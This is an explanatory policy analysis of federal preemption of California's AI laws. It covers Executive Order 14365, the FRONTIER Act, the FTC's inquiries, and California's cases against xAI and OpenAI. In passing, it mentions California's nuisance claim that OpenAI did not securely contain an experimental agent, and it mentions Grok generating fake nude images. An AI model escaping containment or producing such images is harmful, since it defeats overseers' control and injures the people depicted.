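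A president can't repeal a state law with an executive order, which is an instruction to federal officials. He can tell the Justice Department to sue a state, but the suit needs a legal ground, such as a conflict with a federal statute or an excessive burden on interstate commerce. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws", as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Butler campaigns against preemption, but this claim is ordinary constitutional law.

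For Bonta, the scope of preemption matters as much as who imposes it. If Congress blocked only state laws written for AI, he would lose some statutes but keep most of his cases, because he has mainly relied on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and other laws that apply to any business. If Congress also stopped states from applying those general laws to AI companies, he would lose most of the cases too.

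### The December 2025 order and its results

In November 2025, President Trump said the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" for AI (quoted in Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the US attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. California had the most to lose, having enacted more AI regulations than any other state since 2016, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

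A year later, the order had produced few results in court. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, a 2024 law about discrimination by automated systems. Before any judge ruled, Colorado's legislators replaced it with a weaker law that relies mainly on notices to consumers. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but legislators had already postponed the act once because businesses objected to it. By June the administration's effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

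Federal officials also pressured states outside the courts. In Utah a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, proposed a bill on the most advanced AI models. It died in the state senate after the administration sent a letter calling it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator. Such pressure probably works better on the president's own party than on California.

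In March the White House wanted Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, which it called "an inherently interstate phenomenon", and from penalizing developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Under its proposal, states could still enforce general child protection laws, including against AI-generated CSAM.

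In the Grok case, xAI already argues that users are responsible for the images. If Congress enacted the recommendation about other people's conduct, xAI could use that argument as a defense against California's claims about adult women, though the claims about children would probably survive. California would then have to show that xAI itself broke the law by designing Grok as it did and publishing the images.

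The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 on 1 July to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", as quoted by Broadband Breakfast. EPIC replied that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law but does not bind courts, so the FTC would still have to persuade a judge.

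### The bills in Congress

The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It grew out of a much longer draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released in June and which would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer group, opposed that draft because it would have stopped states from passing even light transparency rules. The sponsors narrowed the preemption over seven weeks, and the group now supports the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*.

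They introduced the bill on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill would require large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. The largest would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to check whether they were controlling catastrophic risks, such as a cyberattack that causes $1 billion in damage. The secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

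In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers handle those risks, or incident reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) leaves states free to enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, laws protecting minors, and rules on how businesses and individuals use AI.

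A state might argue that the word "new" in the bill does not cover an obligation the state created in 2025. But the sponsors say they are aiming at existing laws, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53 and statutes in New York and Illinois. A judge would look at the bill's text first, so Congress would do better to list those laws there.

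On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version with what she called "floor preemption", under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not more protective ones. Targeted News Service reported that the full text was still to come. The change would reverse the effect on SB 53 wherever that law is stricter. But deciding which law is more protective would be hard if, for example, California required faster incident reports and Congress required more detailed ones.

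The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed will lapse. Democrats will then control the House. Trahan argued on 1 December that voters had backed limits on AI in the midterm elections and that her party could not wait until 2028 to deliver them (*Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, 2026). Some Democrats want to make lawsuits easier. In October, one House member proposed helping people harmed by AI sue its developers for damages, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

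In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating an AI bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. The bill would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The senators had not published the text, so nobody outside the talks could tell which state laws it would override.

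Anthropic had been circulating a bill of its own. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would need no license, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would be rewritten. The company had a direct interest in whether states may regulate AI, since Bonta had said two weeks earlier that he was looking closely at Anthropic.

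### Which of California's actions would survive

The table compares two general kinds of preemption with the July text of the FRONTIER Act. AB 2013, in the last row, requires developers to publish summaries of their training data.

| California's action | Preemption of AI-specific laws only | Preemption of general consumer law as well | FRONTIER Act, July version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok investigation | Mostly survives | Loses the UCL claims; others depend on the wording | Survives |
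| Lawsuit against OpenAI | Survives | Loses the UCL claim and perhaps the nuisance claim | Survives, but the remedies could shrink |
| SB 243, on companion chatbots | Lost, apart from any exception for children | Lost, apart from any exception for children | Survives |
| SB 53, on the most advanced models | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| AB 2013, on training data | Lost | Lost | Probably survives |

The FRONTIER Act, the July bill, would not block the Grok investigation because fake nudes are not a catastrophic risk as the bill defines one. AB 2013 would probably survive too, because the bill covers disclosures about training only if they relate to catastrophic risks.

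Bonta sued OpenAI under general laws, which the bill protects. But he wants a court order that changes how OpenAI tests its models, and the bill stops states from enforcing an "order" that puts new obligations on developers in the three covered areas. If a judge required outside inspections or prompt incident reports, OpenAI could argue that federal law forbade it, and Bonta could answer that the order merely enforced a general law. It is unclear from the bill's text which argument would win, and the most useful parts of an injunction might depend on that.

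In exchange, he and other state attorneys general could opt in to receive audit reports and sue over violations, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation and each day it continued, compared with the UCL's $2,500. But he would have to notify the US attorney general before suing, if feasible. If the federal government sued first, he could not bring the same claims while its case was pending. If it sued later, his case would stop until the federal one ended. An administration that wanted to protect a company could therefore delay a strong state case by filing a weak federal one.

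### The arguments for one national rule

AI companies generally offer the same model in every state, so one strict state can end up setting the rule for everyone. If Bonta won an order from a San Francisco judge about how OpenAI tests its models, it would affect a product used by Ohioans, who can't vote for or against him. This is a serious argument for federal rules, even for people who don't care about the companies' convenience.

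Companies care more about the cost of complying, since states can define the same term differently, set different deadlines and require separate reports on one incident. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimated that a ten-year pause on state AI rules would save the federal government $600 billion through cheaper purchasing and extra tax revenue from faster growth, according to S&P Global (2025). The estimate is better read as the industry's argument than as a forecast, because the projected growth depends on the assumption that state rules would otherwise hold AI back a great deal.

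The cost argument is also weakest for the laws that the FRONTIER Act would remove, because developers that have spent more than a billion dollars on AI can afford to file three similar safety reports. A small company that uses AI to screen job applicants in 20 states has a better complaint, but the bill would do little to help it.

Expertise is a stronger reason to prefer federal regulation. Federal scientists can test whether a model helps people build biological or nuclear weapons, using classified information that no state has. Bonta's office stood to gain only 12 positions for AI work. The federal government would be the better regulator of catastrophic risks if it regulated them.

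### The arguments for keeping state authority

That condition is central to the states' case. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter AI rules, objects that under the FRONTIER Act states would lose their powers at once, while the licensed organizations meant to check the companies would take years to establish. A simple fix would be to leave SB 53 in force until the federal system was running. ARI also points out that the preemption has no end date. The preemption in the June draft was broader but would have expired after three years, forcing Congress to look at the results.

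States can also start quickly. Bonta sent xAI a formal demand two days after announcing his investigation, although the investigation had no known outcome almost 11 months later. A more reliable advantage is that there are many attorneys general. If one loses interest, or federal priorities change after an election, another can carry on, as Oregon, Virginia and New Mexico did over Grok. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, makes a similar point for the office's own plan, promising "a single standard backed by multiple enforcers".

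Local accountability matters most for harm to individuals. A woman whose neighbor has made a fake nude of her can complain to an official she helps elect, and her state can treat the case as important even if it involves only 50 victims. It seems sensible to have federal rules for catastrophic risks and leave states free to deal with deception, abuse and harm to children. The July version of the FRONTIER Act comes fairly close to that, apart from the gap before federal oversight begins.

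The federal government can investigate AI companies without a new statute. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios (*The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, October 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

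The FTC is using its long-standing authority over unfair or deceptive practices, which closely resembles California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Its inquiries weaken the claim that only states are watching these companies. They also weaken the claim that states are inventing improper legal theories, since federal officials are asking about many of the same things. But the FTC usually can't get a civil penalty for a company's first unfair or deceptive practice, as California can, and a 2021 Supreme Court decision made it harder for the agency to recover money for consumers.

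### Making policy through lawsuits

Critics of state enforcement also object that lawsuits set policy after the fact. A legislature announces a rule and companies adjust to it, whereas an attorney general accuses a company of breaking a general standard that nobody had applied to its product before. Many of these cases settle, so private talks between one elected official and one company may set the rule for an industry, without a public vote or an appeal.

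The objection is weak in some of these cases, because companies didn't need an AI statute to know that they shouldn't make false promises about safety. It is stronger against California's nuisance claim over OpenAI's testing, because no statute specified how securely the company had to contain an experimental agent, and "unreasonable" is a vague standard for engineers to follow. Courts have long developed the law on new hazards this way, and a judge has to approve the result if the company fights. Still, a company may settle a doubtful claim because losing would cost too much.

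Clear statutes would reduce the problem, but preemption can make it worse. If Congress preempted California's AI-specific laws but not its general ones, Bonta would have fewer published rules to enforce and more reason to rely on broad claims. Companies that want to know their duties in advance should therefore be wary of a bill that removes state rules without replacing them.

### xAI's challenge to a disclosure law

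AB 2013 is the kind of advance rule that critics of lawsuits ask for. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 subjects, including where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data. xAI sued Bonta in federal court at the end of December 2025 to block the law. The company relied on the Constitution rather than a conflicting federal statute, so it could win even if Congress never preempted state AI laws.

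xAI argued first that its choice of data was a trade secret. Information can lose that status once a company publishes it, and the Constitution forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. Competitors could learn a lot from an exact list of sources. Bonta replied that the law does not require companies to disclose trade secrets, according to MLex's *California opposes xAI's injunction against AI data disclosure law* (2026). A developer could, on that reading, say that it trained on public websites and licensed books without naming every site.

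xAI also claimed that the state was forcing it to speak, in violation of the First Amendment. Courts give governments more room to require factual statements about a product, such as a list of ingredients, than to make someone express an opinion. Bonta's office said AB 2013 requires "only the disclosure of factual and commercial information." That seems right for details such as when a company collected its data. xAI could still argue that the summaries satisfy public curiosity more than they help buyers decide, which would make them less like a list of ingredients.

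Its third claim was that the law is too vague. A company can't easily tell how much detail a summary needs, and a wrong guess could lead to a UCL suit. Bonta answered that the statute gives enough guidance, and the 12 subjects it lists support his answer.

Each side's own arguments conflict slightly. The more loosely Bonta reads "high-level", the safer xAI's secrets are, but the harder it is for a company to know what the state will accept. xAI argues both that the law is too unclear to follow and that following it would expose particular secrets.

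In early March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. He was not persuaded that xAI had identified specific trade secrets it would have to reveal. The ruling was preliminary, so xAI could still return with better evidence. It would probably have to show the judge, in confidence, a data source that its competitors don't know about and that even a general summary would reveal.
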